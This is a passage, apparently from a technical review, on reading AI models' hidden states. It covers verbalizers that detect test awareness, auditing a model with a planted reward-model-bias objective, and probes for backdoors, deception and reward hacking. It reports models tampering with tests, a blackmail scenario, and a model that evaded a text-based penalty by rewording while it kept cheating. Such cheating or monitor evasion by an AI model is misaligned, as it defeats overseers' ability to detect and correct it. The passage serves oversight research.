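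The 5% threshold is uncertain because it is based on only 50 internal coding sessions. The grader flagged two of them, both conversations about designing evaluations. The 95% interval for that rate runs from about 0.5% to 14%, so a rate of 6% or 7% on an evaluation would not clearly exceed the rate in real coding. Flagging a transcript on a single positive description also magnifies the grader's mistakes. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, about 5% of transcripts with 50 descriptions would contain an error (1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). The rates of 16% and 26% are harder to explain this way.

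On the blackmail test, by contrast, the method found less awareness than the model expressed in writing. A sample of fifty positions out of several thousand will often miss the sentence in which the model voices its suspicion. But even the descriptions of positions right next to that sentence didn't mention a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the rates only to compare evaluations or conditions, not to estimate how strongly the model suspects a test.

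Nobody can observe a model's suspicion directly, so the researchers checked whether the rates changed as expected. Besides comparing evaluations with real use, they steered the model towards or away from awareness of being tested. They made the steering vector by subtracting activations on a matched control prompt from those on a prompt that announced a test. On all six evaluations they tried, steering towards awareness raised the rate and steering away lowered it. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to read more like real requests. The rate fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several of the differences were within the noise.

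These results make it likely that the descriptions track some difference between tests and real use. Šekrst and Geld point out that this does not require the model to believe it is being tested. A state that encodes artificial wording or a typical benchmark format would produce the same results in all three checks. One description counted as showing awareness was "Consistent with swebench task format". A programmer could recognise a well-known exercise without concluding that somebody is testing them, and the grader would not distinguish that recognition from the belief that one is being tested.

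### The auditing benchmark

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether NLAs help an automated auditor find a hidden objective. The target was a version, based on Claude Haiku 3.5, of the reward-seeking model organism for which the J-lens had listed "reward" and "bias" even on arithmetic. Its training included documents about an invented Oxford study that lists 52 biases of reward models. The auditor, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to establish that the model knows its odd habits exploit documented biases in reward models, rather than just list the habits.

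The main rival tool was a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation into a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Someone then labels each direction by looking at the texts that activate it most. The team trained both tools on general text that didn't include the Oxford documents.

| What the auditor had | Outcome |
|---|---|
| No training data, with an NLA | Won 12–15% of runs |
| No training data, with other tools but no NLA | Won less than 3% |
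| All the training data | An NLA raised the win rate |
| Only the pretraining data | Searching the data worked well, and an NLA added nothing |

The last two rows are surprising, because auditors with less data did better. Given data from the later training stages, the agent tended to treat those stages as the source of the problem. With only the pretraining data, it often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost at once.

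The improvement without training data is large in relative terms, but 12–15% is still a low rate. At 13%, an auditor would need five runs for an even chance of at least one correct report, and would still have to work out which report was correct. The NLA also didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits the auditor discovered. It mainly helped the auditor connect a habit already seen, such as adding chocolate to a recipe, to the idea of reward-model bias.

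The team also knew from earlier work at which layer this organism represents reward-model bias, and they trained the NLA there. A real auditor would lack this knowledge. Explanations from an NLA trained at a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models.

### When the verbalizer supplies the answer

A verbalizer is a language model with its own knowledge, so it can describe the target model correctly using no information about it beyond the prompt. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, using the LatentQA decoder and Patchscopes, the prompting method that also turned activation differences into words. They define privileged information as information available from a model's internals but not from prompting it.

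A verbalizer is a model that puts another model's activations into words. To test whether it needs the activations, researchers compared it with an ordinary copy of the model that received only the prompt, as text. The standard test questions are about facts such as the currency of a country mentioned in the prompt. When the target and the verbalizer were both Llama 3.1 8B, the LatentQA decoder and the ordinary copy each answered 64% of these questions correctly, and Patchscopes answered 38%. With Ministral 8B, the ordinary copy did better than either method. A high score on these tests is therefore no evidence that a verbalizer gets anything from the activations beyond what is in the prompt.

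Li and colleagues next tested whether the activations contain enough information to recover the prompt. They trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct text from its activations, then gave only the recovered text to an ordinary Llama. With activations from every position in the prompt, Llama again averaged 64% over the six kinds of question. With a single activation, the recovered text was much less accurate, but the answers still matched those of Patchscopes on about half of the tasks. So a verbalizer could do well by reconstructing the prompt and answering from general knowledge.

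In the most informative control, the target and the verbalizer had different knowledge. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the target on biographies of invented people, each with a country of origin, a favourite food and four other attributes. In one version the attributes fitted the person's name, in a second they were shuffled among the people, and in a third both the names and the attributes were fantasy. In later experiments, they taught the fantasy facts to both models or to the verbalizer alone.

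| What the target knew | What the verbalizer knew | Accuracy of the LatentQA decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that fit the names | Nothing about these people | 72% on country of origin |
| Shuffled facts | Nothing about these people | 3% on country of origin |
| Fantasy facts | Nothing about these people | 0% on every attribute |
| Fantasy facts | The same kind of fantasy facts | 24% on average |
| Nothing about these people | Fantasy facts | 27% on average |

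The decoder's score fell from 72% to 3% when the facts were shuffled, so it had apparently been guessing countries from names. In the last row, the target contained none of the facts, yet the decoder did about as well as when the target contained them. Each attribute had at most ten possible values in the last two rows, so lucky guesses account for part of both figures. Even so, there is no sign that facts in the target contributed anything.

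The zeros are harder to interpret, because the facts may barely be present in the activations. A simple linear classifier that Li and colleagues trained on the target's activations was also right only about a quarter of the time. Their experiments used models with about 8 billion weights and mostly question-answering tasks, so larger verbalizers may behave differently.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) describes a system in which one model converts an activation back into its source text and a separate, frozen model answers questions from that text alone. This lets people inspect what an answer is based on. But a system built to recover the input is poorly suited to finding a tendency that the input doesn't show.

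### Which findings hold up

Li and colleagues did not test NLAs, which differ from the methods they studied. An NLA's verbalizer receives one activation and no question, so it has less information to guess from. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that this makes it less able to draw its own inferences. Still, they observe that it sometimes quotes the prompt word for word, so it recovers some of the input. They also concede that a language model given the full text would do well on their tests of how informative the descriptions are, and they use those tests only to compare NLAs with one another.

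The Russian finding is the best supported. Anthropic typically builds its verbalizers from early snapshots of the Claude model under study, so this verbalizer may have learned from the same faulty examples and produced "Russian" partly from its own weights. Its descriptions would then be poor evidence about any particular activation but still a good clue to the training data. Evidence from outside the verbalizer also supports the tool-call finding, at least on where the number came from.

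The awareness rates are more susceptible to the verbalizer's own inferences. A verbalizer made from Opus 4.6 starts with what that model has learned about SWE-bench. If it recovers enough of the prompt to recognise the benchmark, it can mention the benchmark whether or not the target represents being tested. Rewriting the prompt doesn't remove this possibility, because it also changes the text that the verbalizer could recover. Steering is a better check, since the prompt stays the same, but it shows only that the verbalizer responds to a strong signal that the researchers added. As a text-only control, a copy of Opus 4.6 could read each transcript up to the same 50 positions and write descriptions in the same format, for the same grader. Any awareness that the NLA finds beyond the control's rate would be better evidence that the target itself represents being tested.

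The benchmark result fails the different-knowledge control by design, because the team built the verbalizer from the model organism. The verbalizer therefore started with weights already trained on the Oxford documents, and its descriptions sometimes named the study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that the training probably elicited knowledge the organism already had. This hardly matters to an auditor who wants to know what a suspect model has learned, since the knowledge still comes from that model.

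The verbalizer's own knowledge matters much more on a neutral prompt, where the aim is to find out whether the objective is present in the activations at that moment. The J-lens is a fixed table of numbers, so it has no stored facts to draw on when it lists "reward" for an arithmetic question. A verbalizer built from the organism might mention reward models on arithmetic because of its own training. Giving it activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 would test this, because that model never saw the Oxford study, so any mention of the study would have to come from the verbalizer.

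## Training classifiers on hidden states

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to answer one fixed question, such as whether a model is cheating on a coding task. This leaves it very little ability to draw on knowledge of its own, as a verbalizer can when it describes an activation. A probe can detect only what its training examples define, but researchers can count its mistakes, and it takes so little compute to run that a company can apply it to every conversation.

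### How a linear probe is built

Most probes are linear, which means they read an activation along a single direction, chosen by training. Building one takes five steps:

1. Researchers collect texts and label each one 1 if it shows the property of interest and 0 if it doesn't.
2. They run the model on the texts and record the activation *h* at a chosen layer and position. To predict behaviour in advance, they can use the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything.
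3. A training program finds a weight vector *w*, with one entry for each number in the activation, and a constant *b*.
4. The researchers choose a threshold τ, above which the probe raises an alarm.
5. They test the probe on new texts that played no part in the earlier steps.

The probe turns an activation into a probability as follows:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Training adjusts *w* and *b* to make −log(p) small for texts labelled 1 and −log(1 − p) small for texts labelled 0. In the two-number model, suppose the state (3, 2) has the label 1 and (3, 0) has the label 0. With *w* = (0, 2) and *b* = −2, the first state gets a score of 2 and a probability of 88%, and the second gets a score of −2 and a probability of 12%, so a threshold of 50% separates them.

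Researchers can also find *w* without a training program, by averaging the activations for each label and subtracting one average from the other. In the example this gives (3, 2) − (3, 0) = (0, 2), the same direction.

A probe can score the activation at every token of a text, so researchers must also decide how to combine these scores into one. This choice can determine whether a probe works. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tried to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A linear probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 14% of these requests in short prompts, and 99% when the team hid them in prompts full of harmless code.

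Much of this happens because averaging over a long prompt dilutes the attack's scores. Suppose 50 tokens of an attack score 6 each and every other token scores −2. In a prompt of 100 tokens the average is 2, but in a prompt of 100,000 tokens it is almost exactly −2. The team's preferred probe instead averages over a sliding window of ten tokens and keeps the highest average. It missed only 3% of the long-prompt attacks, although the team had trained it only on shorter prompts. A test on new data is therefore informative only if the data resemble the conditions in which the probe will be used.

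### Thresholds, false alarms and AUC

A probe's detection rate is the share of bad cases it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging raises both rates. The right threshold depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs by weighting false positives on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

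AUC, also written AUROC, summarises a probe without reference to any threshold. It is the chance that a random bad case scores higher than a random harmless one:

AUC = (pairs in which the bad case scores higher + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

Suppose two bad cases score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a bad case with a harmless one, and the bad case scores higher in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

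A probe with a high AUC can still miss most cases when its threshold is set to keep false alarms rare. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of how AI agents mislead users under pressure, includes a probe for false reports, such as a claim to have deleted emails that are still there. On 37 runs with false reports and 295 without, the probe had an AUC of 0.979. But with the threshold set so that only 1% of neutral turns triggered an alarm, the probe caught 7 of the 37. At 2% it caught 21, and at 5% it caught them all. These false-positive rates are per turn, so if alarms on different turns were independent, a harmless run of 20 turns would have an 18% chance of at least one false alarm at the 1% setting.

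The probe in *AgentDecept* used hidden states from a different model than the one that misbehaved. Google's Gemini produced the 37 runs, but the researchers replayed the transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash and recorded that model's activations. Whatever the probe detected was therefore present in the text. This is useful for auditing transcripts, but it is not evidence about information in Gemini's hidden states that its outputs did not show.

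### Probes for backdoors and cheating

The best-known early success was detecting sleeper agents, which are models with a deliberately trained backdoor that persists through safety training. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) reports that MacDiarmid and colleagues detected them in 2024 with an AUC above 0.99. They used the difference-of-averages shortcut to get a direction from "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", then applied that direction at the last token of the prompt. A year later, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported AUCs of 0.96 to 0.999 for strategic deception in a model with 70 billion weights. Neither result comes from neutral prompts, since a sleeper agent misbehaves when its trigger is present and strategic deception requires something to deceive someone about.

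Research on reward hacking now provides much larger tests. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 173,561 attempts by Qwen3-8B to solve programming problems. The model had up to three turns and was told to make the tests pass "by any means necessary". In some runs it could edit the tests as well as its own code. Another language model labelled an attempt as a shortcut if the final files showed tampering with the tests, hard-coded answers or similar tricks. A human annotator, helped by a language model, agreed with 97% of the labels in a sample of 305.

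The researchers trained their detectors on 375 problems and tested them on 315 others. They calculated AUC for each problem that had both honest and dishonest attempts, then averaged the results. A detector therefore couldn't score well just by recognising which problems are more likely to lead to cheating.

| What the detector used | AUC, all problems | Editable tests | Read-only tests |
|---|---|---|---|
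| Hidden states while the model wrote its code | 0.987 | 0.981 | 0.997 |
| 22 simple features of the finished files | 0.985 | 0.991 | 0.973 |
| Hidden states after a question about honesty | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.998 |
| Hidden states during writing plus file features | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.999 |

The combined detector caught 99% of shortcuts with a 1% false-positive rate. It added about 8 milliseconds per attempt, compared with roughly 31 to 33 milliseconds for the detectors that ask the model an extra question. It is a very good tool for developers who want to know whether a coding agent cheated.

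The second row of the table shows that simple checks on the files did almost as well as the hidden states, and did better when the agent could edit the tests. Most of the evidence was therefore visible in the files, which limits what the result can show about hidden tendencies. The LessWrong post *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* describes a small experiment with the same outcome. Its author trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on arithmetic with a planted bug in the program that checked the answers. Probes detected the cheating almost perfectly, but so did string matching. The model had learned only obvious tricks, so the experiment could not show whether probes help with subtle ones.

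The labels in *HACKTRACE* also don't always imply dishonesty. In the runs with read-only tests, the instructions said that recognising the example inputs and printing the expected outputs would count as success. A model that did this was following its instructions, so the probe had detected a style of solution when it flagged the model.

Hidden states have the advantage of being available before the files are finished. The hidden-state detector had an AUC of 0.949 when the model had written three quarters of the final turn. Jiang and colleagues caution that this does not show that the detector can identify a shortcut before the model takes it, because the shortcut may already be in the part that the model has written.

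### Penalising the model for what a probe detects

The best evidence in *HACKTRACE* for using hidden states comes from a different experiment, in which Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B further with reinforcement learning. They rewarded the model for passing the visible tests and subtracted a penalty proportional to the detector's score. Such training could teach a model to fool the detector while continuing to cheat.

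Without a penalty, 82–91% of the passing solutions were cheats. With a strong penalty based on hidden states, that share fell to 1–5%, and honest passes rose from 5–8% of attempts to 27–32%. With the weakest penalty, 81% of passes were still cheats after 120 training steps, because a detected cheat could still receive a higher reward than an honest attempt that failed.

A penalty based on word frequencies in the text failed because the model changed its wording. By step 240, the penalty's AUC on the model's own passing solutions had fallen from 0.96 to 0.14, and cheating had returned to 46% of the passing solutions in training. Most of the new shortcuts lacked the comments that had apparently given earlier ones away. A hidden-state probe that was not used in this training still flagged 96% of the new shortcuts. The training runs lasted only 120 to 360 steps, and nobody designed an attack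 on the probe, so it is unknown whether the probe would withstand longer training or a deliberate attack.

### Goodfire's reward-hacking probes

In September 2026, Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, published *Models know when they’re reward hacking*, which studied far more capable models. It tested Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max on three common benchmarks for AI agents and found reward hacking in 50–96% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark.

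These rates depend on a broad definition of reward hacking. Goodfire's examples include copying a solution from memory against instructions, which clearly bypasses the task. They also include recognising an evaluation and reasoning about hidden tests, which a model could do while still solving the problem honestly.

The researchers found a direction by subtracting average activations on simple synthetic code examples. To learn what it represented, they searched internet text for the passages that activated it most. One was about manufacturers who design processors to do well on a speed test without being fast in normal use. Another was about a program that hid information in an image to retrieve later. The direction seems to represent gaming a measure in general, and it is unlikely to be a quirk of the synthetic examples because it carries over from code to ordinary prose.

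The same search shows why a high reading doesn't establish that a model is cheating. The model was only reading the processor passage, which describes cheating by somebody else. The word "fake" in the Jacobian lens's lists was ambiguous in the same way. The title's claim that models "know" they are reward hacking is stronger than a direction of this kind can support.

Goodfire also reports that its probes caught cases that language models monitoring the chain of thought had missed, and that they generalised well beyond their training data. The first finding would matter most here, since it would mean the hidden states added something to the written reasoning. Both findings come from a company with an interest in selling this kind of product, so replication by others would be especially valuable. The comparison with simple file features is worth repeating on these models, given how close such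 features came in *HACKTRACE*.

### What a label teaches a probe

A probe learns whatever separates the examples labelled 1 from those labelled 0, which may not be what the researchers meant it to learn. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) gives a severe example of this. The prompt states a secret value, 0 or 1, and then an "ally" or a "rival" asks for it. Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B to tell the ally the truth and lie to the rival.

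Suppose a researcher trains a probe for the true value using only conversations with allies. In these conversations, the true value always matches the answer the model is required to give, so the probe can't learn from the labels which of the two to track. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. If one number in the activation represented the true value and another represented the required answer, a probe could use either one and make no mistakes. In conversations with a rival, the two numbers would be opposites, and a probe that used the second would be wrong every time.

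At the final layer, the probe trained on conversations with allies had an AUC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. A score so far below 0.5 means that the probe ranked the cases almost perfectly in reverse, so the information was still in the activations. The low score is therefore not evidence that the model had learned to hide or erase the truth when lying. A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals had an AUC of 1.000 on the same activations.

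The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of better labels. The prompt also stated the secret value outright, so the probe may have picked up a stored copy of it. The conclusion is still mistaken despite both points, because the true value could be read from the hidden states while the model lied.

In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang and colleagues trained some detectors with only successful cheats labelled as cheating, meaning those that passed the visible tests and failed a hidden set. Unsuccessful attempts were labelled harmless. In the setting where the agent could edit the tests, this labelling reduced the AUC for detecting attempted cheating from 0.981 to 0.650 for one hidden-state probe and from 0.962 to 0.303 for another. A developer who wants to detect the inclination to cheat needs to label unsuccessful attempts as cheating too.

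### Recognising the situation without predicting the action

To prevent harm, a monitor has to raise an alarm before the model acts. In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* (ICML machine learning conference, 2026), Fomin, David and LeVi tested whether three promising hidden-state methods could do this and found problems with all three.

The first method derived a direction from the difference between a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and the original. This direction separated the two models with an AUC of 1.000, but its score never crossed the alarm threshold in 143 contexts that the researchers audited just before the assistant's turn. Those contexts may not have preceded any unsafe behaviour, but the score also stayed below the threshold in all 342 cases where the model continued an unsafe course of action that the researchers had begun for it. With no detections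 in 342 independent cases, the true detection rate is probably below 1%.

Perfect separation between two models does not show that a classifier can warn of harmful behaviour, because a direction can identify which model is running without indicating when that model will do something harmful.

For the second method, the team trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the last token of an unsafe opening. The probes identified the prompt's domain with an AUC of 0.999. The best probe for predicting what the model would do next had an AUC of only 0.801, and its accuracy was 5.1 percentage points higher than always guessing the more common outcome. When they trained a probe on one domain and tested it on another, five of the six combinations showed no gain.

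An AUC of 0.801 is well above chance, so the activations did contain some information about the coming behaviour. But the result also shows that activations can reveal the situation very clearly without revealing the model's next action equally well. The failure to transfer suggests that even the 0.801 came largely from features specific to each domain. For instance, a probe might learn that one kind of request usually ends badly, which would not help it with another kind.

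In the third method, researchers applied directions for emotions to Gemma-3-27B in a blackmail scenario. The directions seemed meaningful. The researchers also compared two scenarios that began with the same text and later diverged. The hidden states were necessarily indistinguishable up to the first difference, because a transformer computes each state only from the text so far. An emotion read from the shared text therefore cannot indicate which ending will follow.

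The team also added the emotion directions to the activations, and this changed the model's behaviour. The effect looked less specific once they tried directions for cats, weather, sports and geography. A change in behaviour after steering therefore doesn't establish that the named emotion caused it.

Fomin and colleagues present these as limited negative results about three methods and three models. The results don't show that advance warning is impossible, but they suggest that anyone who claims to have achieved it should show that the monitor works in new scenarios and with new actions, and that unrelated concepts don't work equally well.

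### A baseline that sees only the prompt

Like a verbalizer, a probe can score well by using information that is already obvious from the prompt. Researchers can measure how much the hidden states add by training an ordinary text classifier on the same prompts and labels, without access to the model. The probe's margin over this classifier is better evidence about the model than the probe's accuracy alone.

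In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) compared probes with baselines on 784 factual questions. When a model doesn't know an answer, it can refuse or it can confabulate, which means confidently stating something false. Kazei trained the probes on the activation at the last token of each question, before the model had written anything. The baselines used features of the question such as its words, length, subject and any year it mentioned. One baseline also used the question's expected difficulty, which made it harder to beat.

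The need for a baseline is clearest in a test of whether a question concerned events after the model's training data ended. A probe on Qwen3-1.7B was right 98.2% of the time, but the text features alone reached 94.0–95.2%, because the year in the question nearly always revealed the answer. The probe's high accuracy therefore does not by itself show that the model is aware of the limits of its knowledge.

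| What the probe predicted for Qwen3-1.7B | Margin over the best prompt-only baseline |
|---|---|
| Correct answer, all questions | +2.4 points |
| Correct answer, older events only | +3.0 points |
| Correct answer, obscure older events only | −2.5 points |
| Refusal or confabulation | +7.4 points |

All three margins for correctness are within the variation between test runs. Small positive margins are also likely by chance, because Kazei compared the best of 29 layers for the probe with the best of only four baselines. The margin for refusal is about four times the variation between runs. It was larger, at 9.6 points, on questions about recent events, the only ones the model refused.

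Kazei suggests that the difference arises because the model itself determines whether it refuses, so its hidden states must contain the outcome at some point. Correctness also depends on the world, so the model need not represent whether an answer is correct.

The refusal probe had largely detected the word the model was about to write. Qwen3-1.7B almost always begins a refusal with a phrase like "As of my knowledge cutoff", and when Kazei converted the probe's direction into word scores, the ten highest-scoring words were all versions of "as". Adding a large amount of this direction made 97% of the responses that would otherwise have been confabulations open in that way, but only 30% of them ended as refusals. The rest gave an answer.

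Results from one small model don't generalise well. On the same questions, the refusal margin was 16.3 points for Gemma 2 2B and only 2.2 for Llama 3.2 3B. But on two other sets of questions, the probe for Llama beat the best baseline on correctness by about 25 and 21 points, and most of this margin remained after Kazei left out the refusals. So hidden states can contain much information about whether an answer is right. Researchers have to measure the margin for each model and task, because a probe can have high accuracy whether its margin over the baseline is large or small.

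A monitor that works on finished answers should be compared with a classifier that also has access to those answers. *HACKTRACE* used file features for this comparison. When the prompt is neutral and the answer is ordinary, such a classifier should do no better than chance at telling a faulty model from a clean one. A hidden-state probe that succeeded there would outperform the classifier by a large margin, but it would still need to distinguish a harmful tendency from other effects of training.

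### Bad aims without an internal conflict

Deception probes depend on a mismatch between what a model represents as true or right and what it says or does. Haralambiev argues that a misaligned model need not have this mismatch. If it sincerely holds a bad aim and regards its harmful actions as good, it isn't lying, so a probe trained on lies would have nothing to detect.

The argument requires only that training could lead a model to represent a harmful action in the same way as a helpful one, whether or not the model literally has beliefs. Someone with labelled examples of the harmful action could still train a probe on them directly, without having to determine whether the model is being honest, but they would need to know about the action first.

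Haralambiev offers some experimental support from models with 4 and 7 billion weights. He trained two versions of each to respond with hostility to questions about losing weight, and trained one of them on reasoning that presented the hostility as protecting the user. In the middle layers of the 7-billion-weight model, a deception probe flagged the version without the reasoning 96% of the time and the version with it 21% of the time. But the probe was a poor detector, because it also flagged the harmless original model 33% of the time. In the later layers, it flagged the version with the reasoning 60% of the time, compared with 48% for the original. The experiment shows that training on justifications can change a probe's readings, but it is much weaker evidence that the model came to sincerely believe the justifications.

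He also gives a proof that no efficient probe can predict when such a model will misbehave. Much like Srivastava's result for tests of outputs, the proof assumes a trigger as complex as a cryptographic function. Nobody has shown that ordinary training produces such triggers. The simpler conceptual point is more persuasive than the experiment or the proof.

A model with a hidden goal isn't deceiving anyone when it correctly works out 17 times 23. A probe for active deception should therefore give a low score on neutral prompts like this one, even if the model would readily lie in other circumstances. A low score on such prompts is no evidence that the model is safe.

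### Rare cases and false alarms

Even an accurate probe produces mostly false alarms if the behaviour is rare enough. Suppose a probe flags 90% of bad conversations and 1% of harmless ones, and one conversation in 10,000 is bad. In a million conversations, it would flag about 90 of the 100 bad ones and about 10,000 harmless ones.

| | Bad | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
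| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms are real, or about 0.9%. In general, if *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false-positive rate and *r* the share of cases that are bad:

share of alarms that are real = dr / (dr + f(1 − r))

The same probe can raise mostly correct alarms in a study and mostly false ones in use, because bad cases are usually much more common in research datasets. In the *HACKTRACE* test set, about 20% of attempts were shortcuts. If a probe had a detection rate of 99% and a false-positive rate of 1%, about 96% of its alarms on such data would be correct. If only one attempt in 10,000 were a shortcut, about 1% of its alarms would be correct. If Goodfire's rates of 50–96% are roughly right for AI agents on benchmarks, false alarms are a minor problem there.

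For half the alarms in the first example to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009%, or one harmless conversation in 11,000. To be 95% confident that the rate is this low, researchers would need to test around 33,000 harmless conversations without a single false alarm, and most studies of probes use far fewer.

A probe can still be useful as a first screen. In the example, it reduces a million conversations to about 10,000, and the share of bad ones rises from one in 10,000 to one in 112. A slower, more expensive check can then examine those. If that check also had a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and its mistakes were independent of the probe's, it would leave 81 real cases and about 100 false alarms, which a person could review in a few days. The independence assumption is optimistic, since the second check may well flag the same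 harmless conversations as the probe.

Kramár and colleagues built a system of this type for cyberattack requests. The probe clears prompts with low scores, flags those with high scores, and passes those in between to a language model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the language model, the system had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. Google has since put probes informed by this work into its public Gemini products. These probes screen for harmful requests from users, so their success doesn't show that a probe can find harmful tendencies in a model.

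The second check can remove false alarms, but it is not run on the 10 bad conversations that the probe missed. It also cannot correct for a probe trained on the wrong label. If the probe detects lies and the model misbehaves without lying, the conversation passes without review.

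## When a hidden-state reading supports a claim about behaviour

Researchers can use a hidden-state reading as evidence for four claims about a model, which differ a lot in strength.

| Claim | What it says | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding | The activations carry information about a concept | A probe that works on unfamiliar examples and beats a classifier that sees only the text |
| Use | The model's output depends on that information | A change in the output when researchers edit the representation, and little change after a comparable edit to something else |
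| Disposition | The model tends to act in a certain way under stated conditions | The behaviour itself, in the unedited model, more often under those conditions than without them |
| Deployment | The model will act that way in real use, at some rate | Data on how often the conditions arise in real use, and tests that resemble it |

Each claim can be true while the one below it is false. A model can encode the concept of fraud without using it, or use it only to refuse requests for help with fraud. It can also have a harmful disposition that no user ever triggers. The appearance of "reward" on an arithmetic question is evidence of encoding, and the blackmail attempts by the edited Sonnet 4.5 are evidence of use. Neither shows how often an unedited model would misbehave in ordinary work.

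### Perfect accuracy on shuffled labels

Even a claim that a model encodes something needs more evidence than an accurate probe. Frank (2026) demonstrates this in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, a study of political censorship in open models, most of them Chinese. Frank wrote 24 prompts on subjects the Chinese Communist Party treats as sensitive, such as the Tiananmen Square protests, and 24 matched prompts on other subjects. In all nine models, a linear probe separated the two sets perfectly at every layer tested.

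In Qwen3-8B, the same kind of probe also separated food from technology perfectly. When Frank shuffled the political labels at random, so that they meant nothing, the probe still reached 100% at nearly every layer. The reason is that the probe has to find weights *w* that give the right answer for each prompt:

w · h_i = y_i for i = 1, …, 48

Fitting a linear probe to 48 labelled examples means solving 48 equations with 4,096 unknown weights, one for each number in the activation. A solution almost always exists, whatever the labels are, so perfect accuracy on the training examples is no evidence that the model encodes political sensitivity.

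Testing on new examples is much more informative. Frank trained probes on five of the six political topics and tested them on the remaining one. At the best layer, average accuracy was between 93.8% and 100% in the eight models tested this way. In a similar test with shuffled labels, accuracy was about 50%. So these models seem to encode something that the political topics share. The figures are somewhat inflated, because each test set had only two to eight prompts and Frank chose the best layer after seeing the results. For GLM-4-9B, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, accuracy was 94.8% at the best layer but averaged 78.8% over a band of layers fixed in advance.

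### The same concept with different answers

Human reviewers then classified how four of the models answered sensitive questions in Chinese, with 32 responses per model. A response could fall into more than one category.

| Model | Probe accuracy on an unfamiliar topic | Accurate answers | Propaganda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.0% | 3% | 94% |
| Phi-4-mini | 99.0% | 34% | 9% |
| GLM-4-9B | 94.8% | 88% | 0% |
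| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 93.8% | 0% | 78% |

The probe results do not show these differences. Probes were equally accurate on Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini, but one model answered almost entirely with propaganda and the other mostly evaded the question.

Frank uses "routing" for the learned process that determines what a model does with a concept it has detected. Routing can depend on the language of the question. GLM-Z1, a reasoning model from Zhipu, gave factual answers to all 32 sensitive questions in English but refused 3 of 16 in Chinese. A claim about this model's disposition to censor would be wrong, or at least incomplete, if it didn't specify the language.

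Frank's clearest example of detection without routing is 01.AI's Yi-1.5-9B. Its activations distinguish political prompts, but it refused none of them in English and about 6% in Chinese. This example depends on counting refusals, which Frank argues are a poor measure of censorship. Two newer Qwen models refused nothing in Chinese but received the maximum score for slanted answers. The slant scores don't include Yi, so its answers may be slanted too.

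### Questions that have no answer

A small study posted on LessWrong found a similar gap between encoding and behaviour using questions with no political content. It tested Llama 3.1 8B on 3,369 questions, about 30% of which had no answer because they were subjective, hypothetical or about the future. A probe at layer 15 distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with a balanced accuracy of 97.4%, which is the average of its accuracy on each kind. The model declined to answer only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions.

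The model also declined 641 of the study's 2,337 answerable questions (27%), a slightly higher rate than for the unanswerable ones. Among the unanswerable questions, those it answered had, on average, a slightly stronger "unanswerable" reading than those it declined. A monitor that predicted abstention from a strong reading would have been wrong more often than not.

The probe's result may not show that the model detects when a question has no answer and responds anyway. Subjective and hypothetical questions tend to be worded differently from trivia questions, and the study didn't test how well a classifier could do from the wording alone. The abstention figures are also uncertain. A 3-billion-parameter model classified responses as abstaining or not, and the author checked 15 of its classifications by hand. All 15 were correct, but that is compatible with an error rate of up to about 18%.

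The study also didn't edit the model's representation of answerability, so it can't establish whether the model uses it for anything. The study proposes such an edit as the next experiment. If pushing the activations further towards "unanswerable" made the model abstain more, the model would be using the representation, but too weakly. If nothing changed, the probe may have found information that the model doesn't use when deciding whether to answer.

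### Removing political sensitivity

Frank did edit the models, with a version of directional ablation that has an adjustable strength α:

h′ = h − α(h · v)v

Ordinary ablation uses α = 1, which sets the reading along *v* to zero. Frank used values from 2 to 20 on Qwen3-8B, and refusals disappeared at 8. If *v* is (0, 1), for example, α = 1 turns the state (3, 2) into (3, 0), but α = 8 turns it into (3, −14). The edit that stopped the refusals therefore did more than remove the concept. It reversed the reading and made it seven times as large, far outside the range that Ahmad and colleagues found easy to interpret.

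Qwen3-8B stopped refusing, but only 1% of its 96 responses across a range of edit strengths were accurate. In 39% it described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor in place of Tiananmen, and in another 20% it gave the wrong date. Frank concludes that this model stores its knowledge of the events in the same direction as the signal to censor them. That is possible, but such a large edit might have damaged the model's knowledge even if the two were separate.

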